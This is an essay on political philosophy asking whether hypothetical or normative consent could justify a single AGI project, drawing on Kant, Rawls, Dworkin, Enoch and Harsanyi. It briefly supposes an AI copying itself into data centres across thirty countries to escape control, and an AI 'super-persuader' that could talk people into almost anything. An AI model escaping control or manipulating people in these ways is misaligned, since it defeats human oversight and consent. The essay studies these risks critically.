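It also matters whether the person whose agreement we imagine is a real individual or just a reasonable person. Suppose an old man's house keeps flooding, but he refuses to leave because his wife died there. A reasonable person might move, but he would stay even if he had read every report on the river. So "a reasonable person would agree" can be true when "he would agree" is false. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron separates theories of consent based on a person's will from those based on the reasons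 she has. Kant and Rawls are mainly interested in reasons, whereas a doctor with an unconscious patient usually wants to know what this patient would say.

### Kant's test and Rawls's principle of legitimacy

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant treats the contract that founds a state as an idea of reason, so nobody has to show that people ever signed it. He says lawmakers should ask whether a whole people could possibly agree to each law. A law is unjust if they could not, but if they could, we have a duty to regard it as just, even if they would probably refuse their consent today.

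This test is weaker than most versions of hypothetical consent, because it requires only that people could accept an arrangement, not that they would. In Kant's example, subjects can't call a war tax that everyone pays in proportion unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, since the war might be unavoidable. But a whole people could never agree to a tax that some estate owners pay while others of the same class are exempt. Nor could a people agree to make one class its hereditary rulers.

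A ban on unsafe training that also bound the AGI project would easily pass Kant's test, like the proportionate tax. A rule that let nine countries build superintelligence but permanently forbade Brazil to do so would look more like the exemption for favoured landowners. Kant allowed differences of rank, provided that anyone could rise through talent, hard work and luck, so a project with open membership would do better than a closed one.

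Even if a law passed Kant's test, that would not show who had the right to make it. Kant meant the test for lawmakers, and he thought subjects had to obey even laws that failed it. *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure*, a chapter published in 2025, stresses that the general will in his test belongs to one people at one time, not to humanity at large, and that a people living in other conditions could reject the same law. A world project would therefore have to pass the test for each people separately, unless humanity had already become one people.

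Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, applies to the constitution rather than to each law. Under this principle, political power is legitimate only when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable and rational citizens can accept "in the light of their common human reason". The justification must not depend on a disputed religion or philosophy of life. So a project could not justify its charter by appealing to the value of filling the galaxy with happy digital minds, but it could appeal to everyone's interest in not dying in an engineered pandemic.

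The project would also need a constitution that limited its own board. The constitution the project wrote for its AI would not do this if the board could rewrite it at will.

Whether hypothetical consent supports the project depends largely on who counts as reasonable. If the project dismissed everyone who opposed superintelligence as unreasonable, it could easily claim that all reasonable people would agree to it. According to the encyclopedia, theories that require everyone to share the same reasons tend either to define reasonable people narrowly or to justify very little coercion. Some philosophers therefore require only that people converge on a decision, each for their own reasons. A Catholic bishop and a communist official could converge on a ban on AI that might kill everyone, but they are much less likely to converge on who should run the world afterwards.

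### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and has no force of its own. An actual contract gives a reason to enforce its terms besides the reasons people had for signing it. If you sign a bad bargain by mistake, it may still be fair to hold you to it because you signed.

Dworkin imagines two people who find in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The refusing player would certainly have agreed to throw in such a hand if somebody had raised the point before play. Dworkin thinks the fact that he would have agreed only draws attention to how fair and sensible the proposal is. If the player could show that the proposal was unfair, he would have nothing left to answer. The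 same holds for any ground rule of a game that a player would have accepted beforehand but did not.

Sometimes a hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to a good argument. The player might have accepted a rule only because he badly wanted a game and his opponent insisted. He can then admit that he would have agreed and still think himself lucky that nobody asked him to.

In Dworkin's other example, the owner of a painting doesn't know on Monday what it is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even though he would have accepted that price on Monday.

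Control over AI could be like the painting. Chile, for example, might accept a billion dollars a year today, if offered it, in return for promising never to train large models. If AI later came to do most of the world's work and Chile wanted its own model, the project could not enforce a bargain it had never offered. The project would have a much better case if Chile had actually signed, even though the bargain had turned out badly for Chile.

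A defender could reply that accepting the project is in everyone's interest. Dworkin answers by distinguishing antecedent interest, which depends on what a person knows when she chooses, from actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, a $2 betting ticket with a one in sixty chance of paying $100 is worth about $1.67 on average, so its holder would do well to sell it for $4. It doesn't follow that anyone may take it from her for $4 when her horse is about to win.

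Dworkin's own theory of justice uses a thought experiment of this kind, an imaginary insurance market, to work out what society owes people with disabilities or few marketable skills (Clayton 2015, *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*). This is consistent with his objection, because he uses the market to find out what is fair and doesn't claim that anyone has bought a policy. A defender of an AGI project may use hypothetical consent in the same way. But if she argues that people would agree to the project because it would prevent extinction, she has to show that it would, and that a less powerful project would not.

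### Stark on justifying rules and enforcing them

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent does not bind anyone. If you agree to pay a man $25 to weed your garden, he has a right to the money once he has done the work. If he weeds it without asking and then says that you would have agreed to pay $25, he has no right to anything. She concludes that only actual consent licenses coercion.

But Stark thinks critics are wrong to treat hypothetical consent as a substitute for actual consent, because it is meant to justify principles. In a society where people disagree about religion and morality, we need principles that we can justify to everyone without relying on one group's beliefs. She argues that we find them by working out what suitably idealized people would choose. On this view, the principles are just because such people would choose them, whereas Dworkin assumed that the hypothetical agreement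 only points to a fairness we could have seen without it.

Stark calls principles justified in this way "legitimate", by which she means something close to what Simmons calls justification, not that anyone has a right to rule. An AGI project could therefore have a charter that every idealized chooser would accept and still have no right to make anyone obey it.

The project would need a separate argument that people must obey it. According to Stark, Rawls relied on a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to us. The last condition matters because an American can think Canada's government legitimate without having to obey it. The project would have to explain why its institutions apply to a farmer in Bolivia, and the quality of its charter would not explain that.

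Rawls and the philosopher Thomas Nagel also say that a state whose principles everyone has reason to accept comes as close as possible to being voluntary. Stark finds this somewhat misleading. A patient may have every reason to have an operation, but if she refuses and the surgeon goes ahead, she has not had it voluntarily.

### Enoch on deep commitments

David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) defends hypothetical consent more directly, though not for governments. Enoch begins by sharpening the complaint that hypothetical consent adds nothing to a justification. In the case of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion, the complaint is as follows.

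1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because she wants to live and cares about her family.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to live and cares about her family.
4. So the fact that she would consent adds nothing.

Enoch is willing to accept the first three steps of the argument, but he denies that the fourth follows. The patient might consent because she fears death, obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. Any of these reasons would do, because the doctor needs to know only that she would say yes. Enoch admits that his reply works less well when the condition is "if she were rational", because then we are already asking whether her reasons are good. Theories of government usually rely on that condition.

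To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids her to have one, and the other is a man terrified of needles. Enoch thinks it is fine to treat the man, but at least more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist. The man probably sees his fear as something to overcome, while her faith is part of who she is. Treating people as their deep commitments require is one way to respect their autonomy, and Enoch calls this concern nonalienation.

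Autonomy also includes sovereignty, which means having the last word on certain matters. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Her refusal threatens none of his deep commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his. Telling him that he would have decided differently under better conditions would not justify her refusal.

He thinks politics is largely about sovereignty and concludes that hypothetical-consent theories of political authority are "hopeless". Suiting everyone's deep commitments would count in a regime's favour, but the regime would still be a dictatorship if the people had no say in it.

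An AGI project might make this dictatorship unusually attractive. Its AI could study each person's messages and purchases, and predict better than a spouse could what that person would agree to. It could then consult simulations of all eight billion citizens. A government that ignored such predictions might rule worse. But a woman whose vote the AI had always predicted correctly would still have good reason to object if the project stopped holding elections, because she could no longer vote differently from its prediction or correct a mistake. Kant made a similar complaint when he called it the worst conceivable despotism for a benevolent ruler to decide how his subjects ought to be happy.

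### The unconscious patient

Dworkin accepted that a doctor may give blood to an unconscious, bleeding man who would agree to it. The man loses nothing by not being consulted, because his will already favoured the transfusion at that time and in those circumstances. But in the painting case, the buyer uses what the owner would have said on Monday to override what he says on Wednesday.

Presumed consent works for this patient because of four facts:

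1. Nobody can ask him.
2. Waiting could kill him.
3. The doctor can be guided by the patient's own values.
4. He can refuse further treatment when he wakes.

Unlike an unconscious patient, most people can be asked for their consent. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* tells British doctors to presume that a conscious patient can decide for herself and to seek her consent even in an emergency. Pollsters already ask people about AI regularly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Somebody has to presume or decide on behalf of babies and people not yet born, but that is no reason not to ask the billions of adults who can speak for themselves.

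It is harder to say whether waiting would be deadly. If a rival were weeks away from releasing an unsafe superintelligence, a long consultation could be fatal. But the people planning a single project have more time than a doctor treating an emergency patient. MacAskill's draft treaty has been public since January 2026, which has left plenty of time to consult people about it. The doctor also knows that transfusions work, whereas nobody has tried a single AGI project, and some critics expect it to make the danger worse.

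Doctors who want to know an unconscious patient's values ask her family or check her wallet for something like the card refusing blood that many Jehovah's Witnesses carry. Some people have been just as clear about superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent of Americans think that superhuman AI should never be developed, so a project that built it could hardly presume their consent.

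Others would accept advanced AI on conditions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters wanted the most powerful systems built only if people could shut them down and keep them under human control. A single project might satisfy these people better than a race between companies. But they may not have meant control by one board that nobody else could remove.

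A doctor also has only one patient to consider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than thirty countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Averaging their answers would not give humanity a single set of values like one patient's. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies mathematically how a society could combine many people's consent into a collective decision. One of its principles is that an option should not receive society's consent if only a few people consent to it. But any such method needs people's actual answers.

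Whether the project meets the last condition depends on how it is built. A patient who wakes up and objects to a blood transfusion cannot undo it, but she can refuse another and go home. The General Medical Council requires doctors to tell her what they did and why, and to discuss any further treatment with her. Humanity could similarly refuse to let the project continue if governments outside it could still switch off its data centres. If the project had a decisive strategic advantage, it could continue despite people's objections.

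### When there is no time to ask

All this assumes there is time to ask people. Suppose a laboratory's AI starts copying itself into data centres in thirty countries, and engineers expect to lose control of it by morning. An AGI project has the only system that can stop it. Nobody could consult the thirty parliaments by then, let alone their citizens, so it would be foolish to insist on a referendum. The project would be in much the same position as the doctor, since it would only have to presume that people want to survive.

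This is a good argument, but it justifies only what the emergency requires. The General Medical Council allows doctors to give an unconscious patient the treatment that is immediately necessary to save her life or prevent serious deterioration. If several treatments are possible, they should choose the one that least restricts her rights and freedoms, including her future choices. A surgeon who opens a patient to stop internal bleeding may not also remove a harmless mole. By the same reasoning, the project could shut down the infected data centres and delete the copies, but it could not keep the data centres or take over the thirty countries' budgets. It should also prefer shutting down data centres to building a more powerful system, because the data centres can reopen later, while a new superintelligence might be impossible to remove.

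The project's methods would be untested, so experimental medicine offers a closer comparison than transfusion. In the American Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sometimes allows researchers to test an emergency treatment on people who can't consent, but they must first consult the communities the patients will come from and publish the plan and its risks. An independent committee must monitor the data. The researchers must also work out how long they have before the treatment would be too late, and spend that time trying to reach someone who can decide for the patient. The patient or her representative can withdraw her at any time without penalty.

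The rule also applies only if the researchers have no reasonable way to identify in advance the people likely to need the treatment, because otherwise they could ask those people for consent while they were still well. An AGI project already knows that its emergency powers would affect everyone. It could ask governments now for permission to act if an AI escapes, just as you can agree now to a drive to the airport that may never take place. If it spent years preparing for such an emergency without asking anybody, it could not fairly claim that it had no time to ask.

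If the project did have to act without permission, its presumed permission would end once people could answer, even if some danger remained. The project could tell the thirty governments within hours what it had done. Their parliaments could meet within days or weeks, and a referendum would take some months. For comparison, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives an American president sixty days to use armed force without approval from Congress, plus up to thirty more to withdraw, though presidents have often disputed the law. Sixty days would be a generous limit for an AGI project too. Just as a doctor can't keep a patient sedated and go on claiming that the patient can't answer, the project could not extend its limit by cutting off communications or postponing the parliaments' votes.

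A government might use its vote to refuse further help while copies of the AI were still running on its territory. The comparison with the patient is weaker here, since her refusal risks only her own life and the government's would endanger other countries. The project might be justified in destroying those copies anyway, as a passer-by may take the keys from a drunk driver. But the reason in both cases would be to protect other people, and it would be dishonest to say that the driver had consented.

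Perhaps only a permanent takeover would prevent extinction. Most people would probably rather live under a project they dislike than die, so the project might be justified in taking over. But people who would accept any ruler to stay alive have not expressed a preference for this one. If the danger later passed, or a less powerful body could manage it, their wish to survive would no longer justify keeping the project in charge.

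## The veil of ignorance applied to a single AGI project

People who would accept any ruler to stay alive can't bargain over who it will be. A country that depends on the project's trade can bargain a little, and one that controls the supply of chips can bargain a lot. Rawls designed his version of hypothetical consent to cancel such advantages. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would hold in it. If people behind the veil would still choose a single AGI project, its defenders would have an argument that didn't depend on bargaining power.

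### What the parties know

Rawls calls this imagined meeting the original position and the people in it the parties. Each party acts as a trustee for one member of society and tries to do as well as possible for that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties don't know that person's class, race, sex, talents, religion or aims in life. They also don't know their society's wealth or history. They do know the general findings of economics, psychology and the natural sciences, and they know that whatever someone wants from life, she will need "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, money and standing that lets people respect themselves.

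Rawls thought Locke's contract needed a veil of ignorance because Locke's people know who they are when they agree, so the rich and strong can hold out for better terms. Rawls believed this explained how Locke could accept a state in which only men with enough property could vote. Bargaining power has a similar effect in MacAskill's draft treaty, which gives a majority of the votes to the country most able to go ahead alone.

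The parties choose from a list of theories of justice, comparing them in pairs until they all agree on one. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, including equal rights to vote and hold office. They would also choose fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off as much as possible, which he calls the difference principle. The basic liberties take priority, so people may not be denied the vote in exchange for a higher income.

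Rawls uses the original position to work out what people's own convictions about fairness commit them to. He doesn't say that the agreement reached there binds anyone, so he can accept Dworkin's point that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract.

### Why they choose cautiously

If you had to choose a country to live in, and your worst enemy would then choose your social position there, you would look for the country whose worst position was most bearable. Rawls thinks the parties behind the veil should choose as if they were in this situation, although nobody is out to harm them. Decision theorists call this way of choosing maximin, because it maximizes the minimum.

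Maximin is usually a bad rule. If one lottery pays either nothing or £100, and another pays either a penny or £1, maximin picks the second. Rawls knew this and defended the rule only for choices that meet three conditions:

1. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The cautious option guarantees a result she can live with, and she cares relatively little about doing better.
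3. The other options have possible results that she could not accept.

Rawls later said that the second and third conditions matter most. He thought the parties' choice met all three because they choose once, for good, and everything else in their lives depends on the result. He said that a person who would risk her freedom to practise her religion for a chance of more money doesn't understand what it is to have a religious conviction.

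The parties must also be able to keep the agreement. Ten friends might agree to draw lots to decide who will serve the other nine, each privately planning to run away if he loses. Rawls rules out such agreements. His parties cannot reopen the terms later, and they may choose only principles they could willingly support from any position, including the worst. He calls the difficulty of giving that support the strains of commitment.

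A single AGI project would put this strain on the people outside it. A woman in Niger with no say over its board would have to accept for the rest of her life that others governed superintelligence, because the alternative had looked more dangerous. Perhaps she could accept this if the project kept her safe and stayed within its limits, but she could hardly support it willingly after a faction had seized it.

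The agreement would also put a strain on the project's board. Following Hume, Rawls assumes that questions of justice arise among people of roughly similar powers, each vulnerable to the combined force of the others. A board with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer be vulnerable in this way, so it would have to keep the agreement out of a sense of justice alone.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

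The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a veil of his own in the 1950s, and he thought maximin was irrational. If you have no idea which position you will hold, he argued, you should treat each as equally likely and choose the society with the highest expected welfare. With *n* people whose levels of welfare are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, that is

expected welfare = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

which is simply the average. If nine people have a welfare of 100 and one has nothing, the average is 90. If all ten have 80, it is 80. Harsanyi's chooser takes the first society, and Rawls's parties take the second because the tenth person in the first could never willingly support it.

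Gaus and Thrasher (2015) explain in *Rational choice and the original position* that Rawls and Harsanyi both derive justice from what a rational person would choose under certain conditions. They differ over what that person is like. Rawls also changed his own account of this person, and in his later work he relied less on maximin and more on what is reasonable.

The two veils also hide different things. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person she is. Rawls hides the desires as well, because an unjust society may have produced them. If most people in a segregated town want segregation, an average of their satisfaction will count in its favour. This matters for a project whose AI could change what people want. If the project persuaded everyone to love its rule, it would score very well on Harsanyi's measure, but Rawls's parties would not favour it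 for that reason.

### Who stands behind the veil

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the parties represent the citizens of a single society, which Rawls treats as self-contained. Parties who represented only Americans might well approve an American AGI project. Their choice would not help justify the project to a Bolivian, whom none of them represented.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls applied the veil of ignorance to relations between countries. He imagined a second meeting, of representatives of whole peoples who do not know how large, strong or rich their own people is. He thought they would agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and help societies too poor to maintain decent institutions. They would also set up organisations for cooperation, which could presumably include one that inspected data centres.

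But he thought they would reject a world state. Like Kant, he expected it to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom. Superintelligence makes the fragile empire less likely, because a project that could disarm every army could also put down every revolt, but it doesn't reduce the risk of despotism.

The political theorist Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), and the philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), argued that a single meeting should represent everyone in the world. A person no more deserves to be born in Switzerland than to be born rich, so the veil should hide her country too. Each party there would know that she had only about a one in eleven chance of representing someone from the nine founding countries of MacAskill's draft treaty. Neither concluded that there should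 be a world state. Pogge wanted to divide power among several levels of government, from neighbourhoods to the whole world.

The global meeting suits an AGI project better than the other two. Rawls could start with one society because he treated its members' lives as largely separate from everyone else's, but a project that could govern the world would affect everyone.

The original position also takes account of people not yet born. Rawls's parties all belong to the same generation but do not know which one. He first described them as heads of families who care about their descendants. After criticism, he instead asked them to choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

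### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the choice works. The parties represent everyone in the world and must choose between a single AGI project and several competing ones. One person in ten would be a member of the single project or, if there were several projects, a citizen of a leading country. Welfare runs from 0, for extinction, to 100. If people survive under a single project, a faction captures it with probability *c* and leaves everyone, including the former members, with very little.

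| Arrangement | Result | Probability | Members (10%) | Outsiders (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Single project | It keeps to its mandate | 95% × (1 − *c*) | 90 | 70 |
| Single project | A faction captures it | 95% × *c* | 10 | 10 |
| Several projects | Extinction | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Several projects | Survival | 85% | 80 | 60 |

Harsanyi's chooser has a one in ten chance of being a member. If the single project keeps to its mandate, her average welfare is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 = 72. If several projects compete and people survive, it is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62. Her expected welfare is therefore

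single project: 0.95 × [72 × (1 − *c*) + 10 × *c*] = 68.4 − 58.9*c*

several projects: 0.85 × 62 = 52.7

The single project comes out ahead only if 58.9*c* is less than 15.7, which means that *c* must be below about 27 per cent.

Maximin initially produces a tie, because the worst result under either arrangement is extinction, valued at zero. The usual way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst results, which are 10 under a captured project and 60 for an outsider when several projects compete. The cautious party therefore chooses several projects, and would do so even if the chance of capture were one in a million.

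That looks too cautious, and Rawls would probably have agreed. His second condition requires an option that guarantees a result people can live with, and having several projects doesn't meet it because it carries a 15 per cent risk of extinction. The rule is also unstable here. If the single project removed the last trace of extinction risk, its worst result would rise from 0 to 10, and maximin would favour it however likely capture was.

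Harsanyi's method is steadier but needs numbers that nobody has. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | The single project is better if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 27% |
| Several projects carry a 30% risk of extinction | 42% |
| Both arrangements carry the same risk of extinction | 16% |
| Life under a captured project is worse than death (−100) | 10% |

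Considering future people can also change the threshold for *c*. Someone who will live a century from now can exist only if humanity survives, so the risk of extinction does not affect a comparison made for her sake alone. If capture is permanent, the single project is better for her only when *c* is below 16 per cent. If the parties also count people whom extinction would prevent from ever living, and give them a welfare of zero, the threshold goes back up to 27 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether such people count.

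The veil changes little here. A party who knew she represented an outsider would favour the single project if *c* were below 27 per cent, and one who knew she represented a member would do so below 23 per cent. The member is slightly more wary because she would lose more from capture. In this example, most of the disagreement over a single project comes from different estimates of risk and attitudes to it, which hiding people's positions from them can't settle.

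Rawls's parties expect everyone to comply with whatever they agree to. If so, *c* is zero and they would choose the single project under either rule, since its outsiders get 70 instead of 60. But full compliance is a poor assumption for deciding whom to trust with superintelligence. Rawls himself wanted the parties to ask whether a society's principles would last, given what people are like, and people with unchecked power often break their promises.

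Even an honest project would have to satisfy the difference principle. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) applies this principle, which requires inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, to positions of power that people gain through AI. The project would therefore have to do more than make outsiders better off than they would be under several projects. If it could raise each outsider from 70 to 71 by cutting each member from 90 to 81, it would have to do so.

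The outsiders would still have no vote. In Rawls's ordering, no increase in their welfare could make up for that, so the parties could accept such a project only if they stopped insisting on equal political liberty.

### Whether extinction risk makes democracy optional

Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that the parties have a reason to stop insisting on it. Their argument, which isn't specific to AGI projects, runs as follows.

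1. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they want principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. An existential catastrophe would permanently destroy people's ability to develop a sense of justice and to pursue their own idea of a good life, which are the interests that Rawls's principles protect. The parties therefore care a great deal about preventing one.
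3. Democracies handle distant and complicated dangers badly. Most voters know little about politics and have little incentive to think about it carefully, and politicians who want to be re-elected favour quick benefits.
4. Some liberal system that isn't democratic might do better, and nobody yet knows which system would do best.
5. So the parties have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, and to let societies experiment.

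Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man who has to bet on several races and has seen only one of the horses, which has three legs in casts. He can doubt that this horse will win every race even though he knows nothing about the other horses.

They claim only that the parties have a significant reason, which other considerations might outweigh. They keep all of Rawls's other requirements, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and so exclude autocracy. The systems they think worth trying include giving more power to better-informed citizens and choosing legislators by lot.

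One objection is that democracies already do better than their rivals, with more wealth and fewer famines. Porter and Gibbons reply that liberal institutions such as free trade may deserve the credit, and that most existing rivals are authoritarian regimes, which nobody proposes to copy. Another objection is that democracies could reform themselves, for instance by appointing an ombudsman for future generations or giving younger people extra votes. Porter and Gibbons answer that a reformed democracy might only replace ignorant short-term thinking with ignorant long-term thinking, and that extra votes for the young would themselves break the rule of equal political liberty.

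These replies are fair but incomplete. The fourth step requires only a possibility, and if that is enough to count against democracy, it is also enough to count against most other liberties. For example, a society without freedom of religion might be better at preventing pandemics. Porter and Gibbons accept that the parties might have reason to drop other requirements too, if these turned out to hinder the prevention of catastrophe.

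Porter and Gibbons set aside Rawls's argument from self-respect, that citizens who must depend on others to protect their interests lose some of the standing that makes life seem worth living. They say that unequal votes need not insult anyone, just as letting judges strike down laws doesn't insult people who aren't judges. But citizens can amend the constitution that gives judges their power, whereas the woman in Niger could not amend the project's charter.

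The argument supports a single AGI project less than it may seem to, because an experiment needs something to compare it with and a way to stop it. A country that chose its legislature by lot could compare its results with its neighbours' after twenty years and change back. If a single project had a decisive strategic advantage, there would be no comparable project to judge it against, and nobody could stop it.

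Porter and Gibbons also count permanent, worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives. The capture of a single project could be such a catastrophe. Parties who feared existential risk would therefore have to consider capture as well as extinction. Elections are one of the few known ways to remove rulers who abuse their power.

Finally, Rawls lets the parties use only well-established facts. Porter and Gibbons list misaligned AI among the dangers that are still disputed, so they rely mainly on uncontroversial ones such as asteroids and nuclear war. Those dangers may be enough to raise doubts about democracy. But to choose a single AGI project, the parties would need to know how dangerous AI is and how much safer a monopoly would make it, and estimates of both are highly disputed.

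### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rawls's parties are imaginary, but real people face some uncertainty about who will control superintelligence. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) treat this uncertainty as a real veil of ignorance. They look for policies that people with very different values should favour more strongly if superintelligence is coming.

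Most people would do well to give up a small chance of enormous wealth for a guaranteed share of the gains, because an extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a billionaire. Bostrom and colleagues think much the same is true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. So everyone has a reason to agree now to something like an insurance scheme that would spread both wealth and power, whoever wins.

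Fairness is another reason to share the benefits of AGI. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk, so she should receive a share of the benefits. This might not cost much. By one calculation, if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year.

Some of their other criteria favour central power. They want someone to be able to stabilize the world if it would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, perhaps by establishing a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. They also want governments to be able to make worldwide decisions much faster than they can negotiate and ratify a treaty. Governments could still consent to such decisions by authorizing them in advance, as they could for an escaped AI. These criteria support creating a singleton only as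 a last resort, not in case it proves useful.

People also have a reason to make the agreement early. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that once such systems exist, a person's consent should perhaps count only if she had a qualified AI adviser of her own. An agreement made before then would not need this protection.

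In practice, the veil is only partial. Bostrom and colleagues admit that some places are less likely than others to produce superintelligence. Someone in San Francisco can guess that she is more likely to end up near the winners than someone in Chad, and the boards of the leading companies can guess more than either. The better people think their chances are, the less reason they have to insure against losing. The veil also lifts as one project pulls ahead, and the winner then no longer has any selfish reason to keep its promise.

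Still, this is the most useful version of the veil for someone who wants a project to have consent. If governments signed such an agreement while none of them knew who would win, their consent would be actual rather than hypothetical. The agreement would also be fairer than most treaties, because no government could yet make threats or offers from a position of complete dominance.

### What people choose in an experiment

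Rawls and Harsanyi both predicted how people would choose behind the veil, and psychologists can set up small versions of that choice. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford report five studies with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group of four. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies the participants believed they were people. Some fields had many trees and others few, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest.

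Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could help those with the best fields, which would collect the most trees, or help those with the worst. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which field they would get, and the others chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, and in the next three they were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only charts of the results. The veil then made no statistically significant difference, so its effect may depend on the wording of the options.

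Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in what they chose, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. This is some evidence against the view that people behind a veil are only protecting themselves. But the veil also had an effect in the fourth study, where it is hard to see whom participants were being fair to, since they knew the other group members were bots.

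After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave people a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now have gained by switching, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest but would now have gained by switching, the figures were 29 per cent for the veil group and 33 per cent for the others.

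This is a little like a test of the strains of commitment, but the strain was slight because the second round was hypothetical and the largest harvest bonus was £1.50. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, although in some earlier experiments people preferred a mixture that guaranteed the worst-off a minimum and then maximised the total.

The experiment also tested how an assistant should distribute its help. Participants did not choose who should own it, whether there should be only one, or who could switch it off. Someone who wants an AI to help the worst-off first may still object to the people who control it, just as a patient may accept a hospital's rules for allocating beds but deny that its managers should run the city.

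### Two projects with the same charter

Suppose the parties overcame all these difficulties and unanimously chose a single AGI project, with a charter that strictly limits its board and gives everyone a fair share of the benefits. Now suppose that two groups, one in Toronto and one in Seoul, adopt this charter word for word, and that their staff are equally competent and honest. The charter allows only one project to build superintelligence, so each group orders the other to stop.

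Both projects are exactly what the parties chose, so the choice gives neither Toronto nor Seoul a claim against the other. The parties can choose only a kind of project, not a particular one, because Rawls requires their principles to be general. This rules out proper names and descriptions rigged to fit one candidate. Without this rule, a party could propose giving power to whoever lives at her own address, which would make the veil useless.

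Philosophers call this the particularity problem, and it arises for states too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Simmons argues that we owe our moral duties to everyone, including people in other countries, so these duties can't explain why a person should obey one particular state.

A defender could propose a general rule for breaking the tie, such as giving authority to whichever project adopts the charter first. But that would reward racing, one of the main dangers a single project is supposed to remove, so cautious parties would probably refuse. They might prefer the project with the better safety record, but then somebody would need the authority to judge the records. Or they might let the world's people or governments choose between the two projects. That would be a good rule, but the winner would then get its authority from an actual choice.

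The veil of ignorance supports the charter but doesn't settle who may act on it, because any argument from behind the veil for Toronto's project would apply equally to Seoul's. This holds even if the Seoul group never gets started and Toronto has the only project. Similarly, if a builder brings you plans for a new kitchen that are exactly what you would have asked for, the builder may not start knocking down your wall, whether or not a second builder has brought you identical plans.

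## Normative consent: when refusing would be wrong

The owner of a kitchen may send a builder away for any reason or none. But in an emergency, refusing to cooperate can be seriously wrong, and it is less clear that a wrongful refusal should leave a person free not to cooperate. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, argues that such a refusal sometimes has no effect. If he is right, an AGI project might have authority over people who reject it, provided that rejecting it is wrong.

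### How a refusal could be void

Consent theorists hold that nobody has authority over you unless you agree to it, and that some agreements, such as those made under duress, are void. But, as Estlund points out, they set no standards for refusal, so on their view someone who refuses out of spite escapes authority just as completely as someone who refuses for excellent reasons.

This mismatch proves little by itself. A consent theorist could say that the standards exist only to make sure a yes expresses what the person really wants, and that a spiteful no already does this. But on that view, a person's consent to become a slave would be valid if he sincerely wanted it. Most consent theorists reject this and accept that some agreements are void because they are immoral. Estlund asks them why immorality can't also void a refusal.

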